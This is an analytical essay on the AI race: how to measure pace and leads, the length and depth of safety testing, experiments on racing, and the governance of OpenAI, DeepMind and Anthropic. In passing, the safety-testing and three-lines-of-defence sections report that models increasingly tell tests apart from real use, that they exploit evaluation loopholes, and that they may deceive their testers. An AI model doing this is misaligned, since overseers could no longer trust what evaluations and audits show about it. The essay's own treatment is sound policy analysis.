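Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. An evaluator who picks a measure after seeing the results could probably find one to support either conclusion, so evaluators should choose the measure beforehand.

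### Leads and unreleased models

The usual measure of a lead is the release gap, the time between one company's release of a model and another company's release of one that matches it. The average gaps of seven or eight months between American and Chinese models are release gaps. They describe how long it took to match older models, and a rival that has since sped up may need less time to match today's.

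The larger problem is that companies have their models for some time before releasing them. If both companies' dates were known, the true gap would be

true gap = release gap + (leader's holding time − follower's holding time)

where holding time runs from the day a company first has the capability to the day it releases it. Suppose the release gap is seven months, the leader held its model for four months and the follower held its own for one. The true gap is then ten months. If the leader released at once and the follower waited three months, the true gap is only four.

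OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is further along than GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, so they partly show progress that release dates don't. METR left the internal model out of its trend. Outsiders can't work out the corresponding figures for companies that publish nothing.

The formula also shows how a rule could change the apparent lead without changing the real one. If the leader had to wait three more months before each release, its release gap over an unregulated rival would shrink by three months even if development did not change. To avoid confusing the two, a regulator could ask each company, in confidence, when an internal model first reached an agreed score. Confidentiality matters because publishing the comparison could intensify a close race, as the models of information in races predict.

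### Safety effort

Testing time has drawn more public complaint than any other form of safety effort. Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they had once had several months. Its sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 the same month, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have elicited better performance from the model.

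These reports are good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence that it got worse, since OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The number of days also doesn't measure how much a test reveals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe a comparison of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, with 36 capability tests. Recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. So a company could keep its testing time constant and still learn less about each new model.

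A regulator would do better to ask which tests a company ran on the version it released, what problems it found, and whether any of them delayed or changed the release. If problems found in testing have never delayed or changed a release, the testing may be mostly a formality.

The size of a company's safety staff depends on which jobs count as safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. A count that included everyone who filters harmful requests would have been much larger, and might have risen. Because companies can relabel jobs, counting the people who do a fixed list of tasks is more reliable.

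Both the amount of computing power a company gives to safety research and the share of its total that this represents are worth recording. If safety computing doubles while total computing triples, safety researchers can run twice as many experiments, but their share falls by a third. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date" to its Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. That amount was fixed, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more. *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised computing power. Gan's model assumes a safety share of 5%, and outsiders have little basis for saying whether that is too high or too low.

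Outside reviewers can check some of this. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, based on examples that the public version omits.

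That review shows why a low level of harm is a poor measure of safety effort. A company whose models are too weak to do much damage will have a good record whatever precautions it takes, and that record could worsen quickly as the models improve.

Reviewers may also be unable to publish what they learn. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable in a close race, but such redactions make it harder for outsiders to see how the race is going, unless a regulator can read the unredacted version.

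### Is competition the cause?

If these measures show that a company is taking less care, an evaluator still needs some idea of what it would have done under less pressure before blaming competition. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is the most direct attempt so far to observe people in an AI race, but it does not quite answer that question.

The experiment's 338 volunteers played in pairs. Each round, a player who chose safe development earned 1 point if the opponent also chose it and 0.6 if not. A player who chose unsafe development earned 2.4 points if the opponent played safely and 2 if not. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points but then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the maximum risk multiplied by the share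 of rounds the winner had played unsafely. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had played unsafely half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, done after the planned tests failed to find the effects they were looking for. One of those tests was whether people's willingness to take risks predicted their choices. In the exploratory analysis, when a player was level with their opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

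People who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this depended on the previous round. If both players had just chosen safely, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is fragile, with a *p*-value of 0.048 in one of the two fullest analyses and 0.113 in the other. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafely themselves. For those players, when the opponent had just chosen safely, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices in the same estimates.

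For a regulator, the experiment's greatest limitation is that it varied the danger but not the competition, since every volunteer had one rival and the same prize. Giving some players no rival, or a much smaller prize for winning, would better test whether competition reduces care.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game in August 2026, with groups of two to five players. Before interpreting any choices, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game by asking 41 questions about things like the rules, the current score and expected payoffs. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving the models correct arithmetic, or changing the labels on their answers, could change how they played afterwards.

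Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to their opponents and to their position in the race. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because the players share a fixed benefit in each round, so adding a rival also lowers the payoff from playing safely. When everyone plays safely, each player earns 1 point in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race. These results are also exploratory and apply only to the models and prompts tested. They do not show how a company's board would behave, and they should make us wary of forecasts based on simulating the AI race with chatbots.

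Better evidence on cause comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit, and nearly all structures end up in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with dates and standard quality scores attached. This let Hill and Stein measure each part of the race:

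- **Potential.** They predicted how much attention a structure would attract, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand.
- **Competition.** They counted how many teams deposited structures of the same protein at around the same time.
- **Speed.** They took the time between collecting the experimental data and depositing the structure.
- **Quality.** They used technical scores, such as how fine a level of detail the data resolve and how well the finished structure fits them.

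Proteins with more potential attracted more competition, and teams solved their structures faster and at lower quality. This pattern alone doesn't prove that racing lowered quality, since the most important proteins might also be the hardest to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to solve large numbers of structures and who had less reason to care about publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and hurried, lower-quality work was much weaker in these groups. If difficult proteins were the whole explanation, the groups' work should have shown a similar drop in quality.

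*Scooped!*, a companion paper by Hill and Stein, found that teams that lost a race still received about 45% of the combined citations. Structural biologists in a survey overestimated the penalty for losing. If AI companies do too, better information about what second place is worth might reduce the pressure to race a little.

The general mechanism probably applies to AI, because skilled professionals with reputations to protect still cut their work short when they feared being beaten. The size of the effect does not carry over, since Hill and Stein had thousands of protein structures and an agreed measure of quality, while frontier AI has a handful of companies and no agreed measure of safety. A later team can also redo a poor structure, but a serious AI accident may be impossible to undo.

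Their method is easier to reuse than their numbers. An evaluator with access to companies' records could compare how a company tested models released within a few weeks of a rival's launch with how it tested models released at quieter times. If the first group consistently got shorter or shallower testing, and the models were otherwise similar, that would be fairly good evidence that competition was the reason.

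### A procedure for judging a measure

Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring that outside evaluators have 60 days with every frontier model before its release. An evaluation of the rule could go as follows.

The evaluator should set a baseline before the rule is announced, because companies that know a rule is coming may hurry models out to avoid it. The baseline should cover the chosen measures of pace and safety effort over at least the previous two years, and the evaluator should write down in advance what result would count as success. The choice of period can decide the answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's own safety policy as setting a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,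 2026), METR's assessment put recent progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later. A baseline that ends between those dates would make Anthropic look as if it were accelerating and OpenAI look steady.

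To estimate how much a rule slows AI development, an evaluator needs a comparison, and the simplest is a set of developers that the rule does not cover. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that covered companies gained 2.0 points a month on a capability index before the rule and 1.2 after it, while uncovered companies went from 1.6 to 1.5. The covered companies slowed by 0.8 and the others by 0.1, so the estimated effect is a slowdown of 0.7 points a month. This works only if the rule does not affect the uncovered companies. If they speed up to 1.9 because researchers and customers move to them, the same subtraction gives 1.1 and exaggerates the slowdown. The evaluator should therefore also report the change in the most capable model anywhere, covered or not. Bringing companies under the rule at different dates would provide another comparison, though with only three or four companies any estimate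 would be rough.

**3. The evaluator should check whether activity moved elsewhere.** A company could spend the 60 days using the new model internally to develop the next one, which would slow releases but not research. It could also call a new model an update, or do more of its work in a country without the rule. Other measures also shift activity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and discussed the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A cap on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. To detect such shifts, the evaluator needs to see internal models, staff assignments and the use of computing power, as well as releases.

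**4. The report should cover pace and safety separately.** For pace, it should give the change in the doubling time or index slope, with its margin of error. Some effects will be too small to detect. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects Anthropic's training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. For safety, the report should list what testers found and what the companies fixed. If testers find more problems, the models may be worse or the testing may be better. One way to tell is to give evaluators some models with planted faults and measure what share of the faults they catch. If the 60 days raised that share from 40% to 70% and left the doubling time at 3.6 months, the rule would have improved testing without slowing the race, and a legislator who wanted a slowdown would need a different policy.

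## Choosing who owns and controls the company

Testing rules constrain a company from outside, but founders and investors can also change who makes its decisions, as can a state attorney general when a charity is involved. In race models, such changes could slow a company in two ways. Directors who count harm to outsiders would accept delays that a self-interested company would reject, and owners who can keep less of the gains from winning have less reason to hurry. Whether a legal form has either effect depends on who can order a slowdown, who can remove that person, who can sue, and what happens when the company runs short of money.

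### Six forms of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors and the board appoints a chief executive. Either the board or the chief executive can slow the work down, but shareholders who dislike the result can replace the board. Each form in the table changes part of this arrangement.

| Form | Who can order a slowdown | Who can remove them | Who can sue over the mission | When money runs short |
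|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board | Usually nobody but the board itself | The state attorney general, occasionally a donor | It can't sell shares in itself, so it needs donors or a for-profit subsidiary |
| Capped returns | Whoever already runs the company | No change | Whoever has a contractual right to the money above the cap | Investors ask for a higher cap, or none |
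| Public benefit corporation | The board or chief executive | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | New investors may want it to drop the status |
| Trust that elects directors | The directors it chooses | The trust | Depends on the trust's terms | Investors may press for changes to the trust |
| Founder control | The founders, if they agree | Nobody, until their special shares lapse | Other shareholders, if directors breach their duties | The company can sell shares without the founders losing control |
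| Stock market listing | The board or chief executive | Shareholders, unless founders or a trust hold the votes | Shareholders, including over misleading statements | It can sell more shares, but for less if investors dislike its plans |

Companies can combine these forms, and Anthropic now uses the last four at once.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, also requires directors to weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But the duty is weak. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Almost any training schedule, fast or slow, would pass that test. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can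 sue to enforce the duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

The public benefit corporation form permits a slowdown without requiring one, but that permission is still useful. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account. Similarly, the directors of an AI company with this form could turn down a rich buyer who planned to cut safety research.

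Owners can also easily drop public benefit status. Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The change probably made little difference to xAI's pace, since the company had released its first chatbot, Grok, less than four months after its public launch, while it was still a public benefit corporation.

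### OpenAI, from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders thought an organisation with no need to earn a return could put the public first. Nobody owned OpenAI, and the board chose its own members. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, which was far too little to train frontier models.

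In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. On paper, OpenAI was still unusually free to slow down. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, and in its 2018 charter OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success and help it instead.

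The board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within days and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

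An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a board orders a slowdown, but much better evidence about whether a board can hold to a decision that its staff and investors oppose. The directors had the legal authority to refuse Altman's return, but they mostly controlled the work of people who could leave within a week for a company with plenty of computing power. If the board had held out, OpenAI would have slowed down a great deal, but the race as a whole might have slowed very little.

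Investors then put pressure on OpenAI to change its structure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank could withhold billions from a later round on similar grounds. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but give up control.

Who could object? Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued, but in March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the restructuring before trial. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a stronger position, because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went through that October on conditions that OpenAI had agreed with the two states:

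- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. It holds 26% of the shares.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to the way the company is governed.

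The second condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, which would let the directors trade safety against profit. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill finds it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

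The third condition covers only a halt on release, which keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but the company might still use the model internally to develop the next one. The power is therefore aimed at safety and could leave the pace of research almost unchanged. An attorney general who also wanted to influence the pace would have to ask for authority over training runs and internal use.

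### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy

DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014 and got a promise of an ethics board. Over the following years they tried to negotiate more independence. One proposal was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, based on the argument that a single company should not control such powerful AI. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the talks had ended without a deal.

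The founders had little to bargain with by then. Google owned the company and was covering its losses, which reached £477 million in 2019. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to compete more effectively. DeepMind's founders had given up legal control when they sold the company, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit kept it even after losing the struggle over Altman, so the attorneys general could defend that control in 2025. Anyone who wants the power to slow a company down should probably secure it in a written agreement before accepting money from a buyer or investor.

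### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the main innovation in its corporate structure was to add a trust with a special class of shares.

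The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as insulated from any financial interest in the company. Their single Class T share pays nothing, but lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter from shortly before the listing, reports that the company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

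Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, describes an opaque body that can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions make sense if the power is indirect. Trustees who wanted a slowdown could advise one. If the company refused, they could replace their four directors with people who agreed, and the new majority could then instruct the chief executive or appoint another. That might take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn about the decision they wanted to stop.

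The trust can also lose control if one of its seats is left empty. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four board seats. While the fourth was vacant, its directors made up half of a six-person board, not the majority the trust was entitled to. Under the charter at that time, loops notes, the chief executive could break a tie.

Much depends on who the trustees are. The four in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A trustee from outside the field might be harder for colleagues to sway, but would also depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain the danger.

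The trustees may also not be fully independent of the company. The founders helped to select the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The fifth seat fell vacant in August when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). However Cuéllar acted as a trustee, his move shows that a seat on the trust can lead to a senior job at the company. A waiting period before trustees could take such jobs would make their independence more credible.

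### What the listing changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" that gives ordinary investors very little power. The seven founders hold one Class F share through a joint company. The share pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

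Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' vote, and that they keep it even if they give away nearly all their own stock (each has pledged to give away 80%). If most of them can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days. Until then, Anthropic warns in its prospectus, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

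After the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms would make it hard for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly, but they would also make it hard for shareholders who wanted more care to replace directors who were racing recklessly.

The trust can also be overruled. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees hold a special class of shares for voting on a few protected matters. OpenAI's board learned how much power its staff had only after acting against their wishes in 2023. Anthropic's structure formally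 gives employees some of that power, and a trustee would have to expect employees whose savings are in Anthropic stock to weigh in on any long delay.

The founders are well protected from impatient shareholders, but Anthropic does not promise investors a slower pace. It tells them that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative but wants other pacing measures to cover the whole industry. He also concludes that its business plan relies on automated AI research, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Frazier could not find any explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

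Shareholders are only one source of pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. It then raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Together these sums would cover less than a third of the commitments, so the rest has to come from customers or new investors. A long pause that lost it customers could leave Anthropic unable to pay for computing power it had already ordered. Amazon and Google, which supply much of that computing power, hold shares without votes, but they can still influence Anthropic because it owes them money.

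Anthropic is in a better position than a company that depends on its next funding round. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and 11 days after the listing it announced a six-week delay to its next training run. The structure evidently allows a modest delay. But Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, announced the delay and defended it in public, so it is evidence of what the founders want and doesn't show whether the trust could make them do something they opposed.

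### Shrinking the prize

Capped returns and windfall clauses reduce what the winner of the race can keep without changing who controls the company. OpenAI's first cap limited investors to 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap would not affect a share of $800 million. Such a cap therefore changes incentives only if the company becomes enormously profitable, though that is the case people worried about the race mostly have in mind.

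Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how low a cap would have to be. Its three companies each end up worth *B* if they survive, and the winner gets an extra 3*B*, for a total of 4*B*. Suppose every company's owners have to give up anything above a cap, and care only about what they keep. The racing hurdle, meaning the amount by which a month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing company will accept it, changes like this:

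| Cap on a company's final value | Extra value of winning | Racing hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| None, or anything from 4*B* up | 3*B* | 8.3% a month |
| 3*B* | 2*B* | 6.8% |
| 2*B* | *B* | 4.5% |
| *B* | Nothing | 0.8% |

The hurdle for a capped company is the same whether or not its rivals adopt a cap, but the hurdle for uncapped rivals stays at 8.3%. A flat levy does not weaken the race in this model. If every company gave away half of its final value, win or lose, first place would still be worth four times as much as second, and the hurdle would not change. To weaken the race, a measure has to take a larger share from the winner than from the other companies.

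The calculation also assumes that the people in charge place no value on the money they give up. At OpenAI, returns above the cap were to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A director who believed the nonprofit would spend trillions of dollars wisely had as much reason to want to win as without the cap, so the cap reduced the investors' prize more than it reduced the board's.

The Windfall Clause avoids part of this problem by committing the money to the public. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a promise that companies would make in advance, while enormous profits still seemed unlikely and the promise cost little. Companies would pay more as their profits grew relative to world output. Under one possible schedule, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything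 above that. If world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $5 trillion in a year, it pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion. It pays $809 billion in total and keeps about 84% of its profits.

That would be by far the largest donation in history, yet the winner would still keep most of the prize. On such a schedule, the clause seems better at spreading the benefits of AI than at slowing anyone down. It could help more by making losing less frightening, as in the 2021 extension of the Armstrong model. But a company that rich might be hard to sue if it refused to pay.

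OpenAI dropped its caps on investor returns in its 2025 restructuring, under pressure from competition for capital. Altman explained that the caps had made sense when one effort looked likely to dominate, but not with many strong companies in the field. He is probably right about what investors will accept. If so, voluntary caps are most likely to fail in a close race, when a smaller prize would do the most good, because investors can move their money to an uncapped rival. Only a measure that covers every company, such as a tax, removes that option.

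### A slower company, or one more competitor?

Even a new frontier company that puts its mission first may speed up the race. It may choose to wait when others would not, but its presence gives them more reason to hurry. In Gan's formula, going from two companies to three raises the racing hurdle from 5.0% to 8.3% a month if the size of the prize stays fixed.

Anthropic's early history fits this worry fairly well. It had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's decision showed that a company with a mission may give up a commercial advantage for it. But Anthropic did not have its trust yet, so the founders deserve the credit, not the structure. Four years later, the company is level with OpenAI at the frontier, and the leaders would probably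 feel less pressure without it.

Amodei proposes a Race to the Top, in which pressure from recruits, customers and publicity leads rivals to copy a company's responsible practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him denying that this means rushing to finish safe AI before others finish unsafe AI. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

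There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies ahead of an international AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. These policies also mainly affect safety, and a company can copy a rival's testing rules without changing its own release schedule.

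Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence, and draws others into both. If the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that is a bad trade. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second or joint first place, which weakens the case for trying to lead. Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about the recruiting mechanism, because candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts talent.

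Other critics go further and argue that the founders had already sped up the field before they left OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. If that is right, it also weakens the case against founding Anthropic, because they would probably have gone on building large models at OpenAI or elsewhere anyway. No one can know whether they would have made OpenAI safer by staying. The crisis of 2023 might have gone differently with more of them on the staff, or they might have signed the letter like nearly everyone else.

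Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a more general reason to expect little from a change at one company. When each of many competitors gains by pushing ahead regardless of what the others do, only measures that change the competition itself might succeed. A new legal form changes only how one competitor weighs its options. It would matter more if many companies adopted it, but investors can always fund a company without one, and an owner can drop it, as happened at xAI.

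There are still good reasons to choose a mission-bound structure. Its directors can accept a common rule that costs shareholders money, share safety findings, or refuse to sell to a careless buyer, with less fear of a lawsuit. A founder or attorney general who wants the structure to do more than permit these choices has to write specific powers into the company's governing documents. The documents could name the body that can stop a training run as well as a release, give it direct access to internal test results, and require its consent before the company changes its legal form. They could also set a deadline for filling empty seats and reserve enough cash to pay staff and suppliers through a pause of perhaps six months. Anthropic could start by publishing the trust agreement, which, as loops complained in October, outsiders had not been able to read.

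Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". An evaluator could make that test fairly concrete by looking for cases where a board or trust delayed a model that the chief executive wanted to train or release, then checking whether the delay held and whether the people who ordered it kept their seats.

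## Organising the units inside the company

A board or trust can delay a dangerous model only if it learns about the danger in time. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on the chief executive, who may be the person most eager to release the model. So what directors learn depends on who builds the models, who tests them, and whom the testers report to. A company can reorganise its building and testing units much more easily than it can change its owners, but a chief executive can also undo a good arrangement just by issuing a memo.

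### Design choices below the board

| Choice | Likely effect on pace | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Research is separate from product | Slower path from research to release | Fewer launch deadlines for researchers, but less influence over products |
| The safety team reports to someone outside the unit whose models it tests | Little, unless it finds problems | That unit finds it harder to bury a finding |
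| Safety research has reserved computing power | Slightly slower, if the computing power comes out of capability research | More experiments and better tests |
| Someone other than the launching executive can hold a release | Later releases, though internal use may continue | Better protection for the public |
| An audit unit reports to the board | Small delays | Directors learn whether the other safeguards work |

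Separating research from product can help or hurt safety. Researchers in a separate laboratory can work on a hard problem for years without a launch date. But if safety researchers work there too, they may have little say over the models that customers use. Merging the two brings safety staff closer to those models but also exposes them to the product team's deadlines. The effect on pace is easier to predict, because a merged unit can put all its computing power into one large model instead of two smaller ones.

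A safety team's reporting line matters most when a problem turns up late. Suppose the team finds a serious fault two days before a launch. If its head reports to the executive in charge of the launch, that executive decides both whether the fault is serious and whether to delay the launch. If its head reports to someone else, the two sides have to take their disagreement to a more senior person. If the head also had the right to go to the board, the chief executive could not settle the disagreement quietly.

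Promising computing power to a safety team has a similar weakness if the team has to request each allocation. Product teams need the most capacity just before a launch, which is also when a new model most needs testing. The power to hold releases, which the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has, doesn't cover a company's internal use of its models. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a rare example of a hold on internal use.

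### The three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence", a framework that became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could use it:

- **The first line** is the researchers and product managers who build the models. They also manage the risks, for example by testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and adding filters if it can.
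- **The second line** is the risk, legal and compliance staff. They help the builders, write the standards for such tests, and challenge results that look too reassuring.
- **The third line** is internal audit. It checks whether the tests happened as described and whether the second line ever pushed back, and it reports to the board.

The first two lines report to management. The third, internal audit, is a specific unit with its own reporting line outside management, so an ordinary safety team that reviews its own company's models does not count as internal audit in this sense.

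Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the difference by what each officer reports to the board. The chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that report. Schuett gives several reasons why directors might need the second report. Developers may never test for some dangerous abilities, and a laboratory test may not predict what a model does in use. The people who run the tests often helped to build the model and want to release it. A model could also behave well only because it is deceiving its testers.

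Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of what a model's abilities require. A pause would be very expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether that conclusion was honest. An employee who disagreed could tell the auditors, who would be easier to trust than a manager because they do not report to management.

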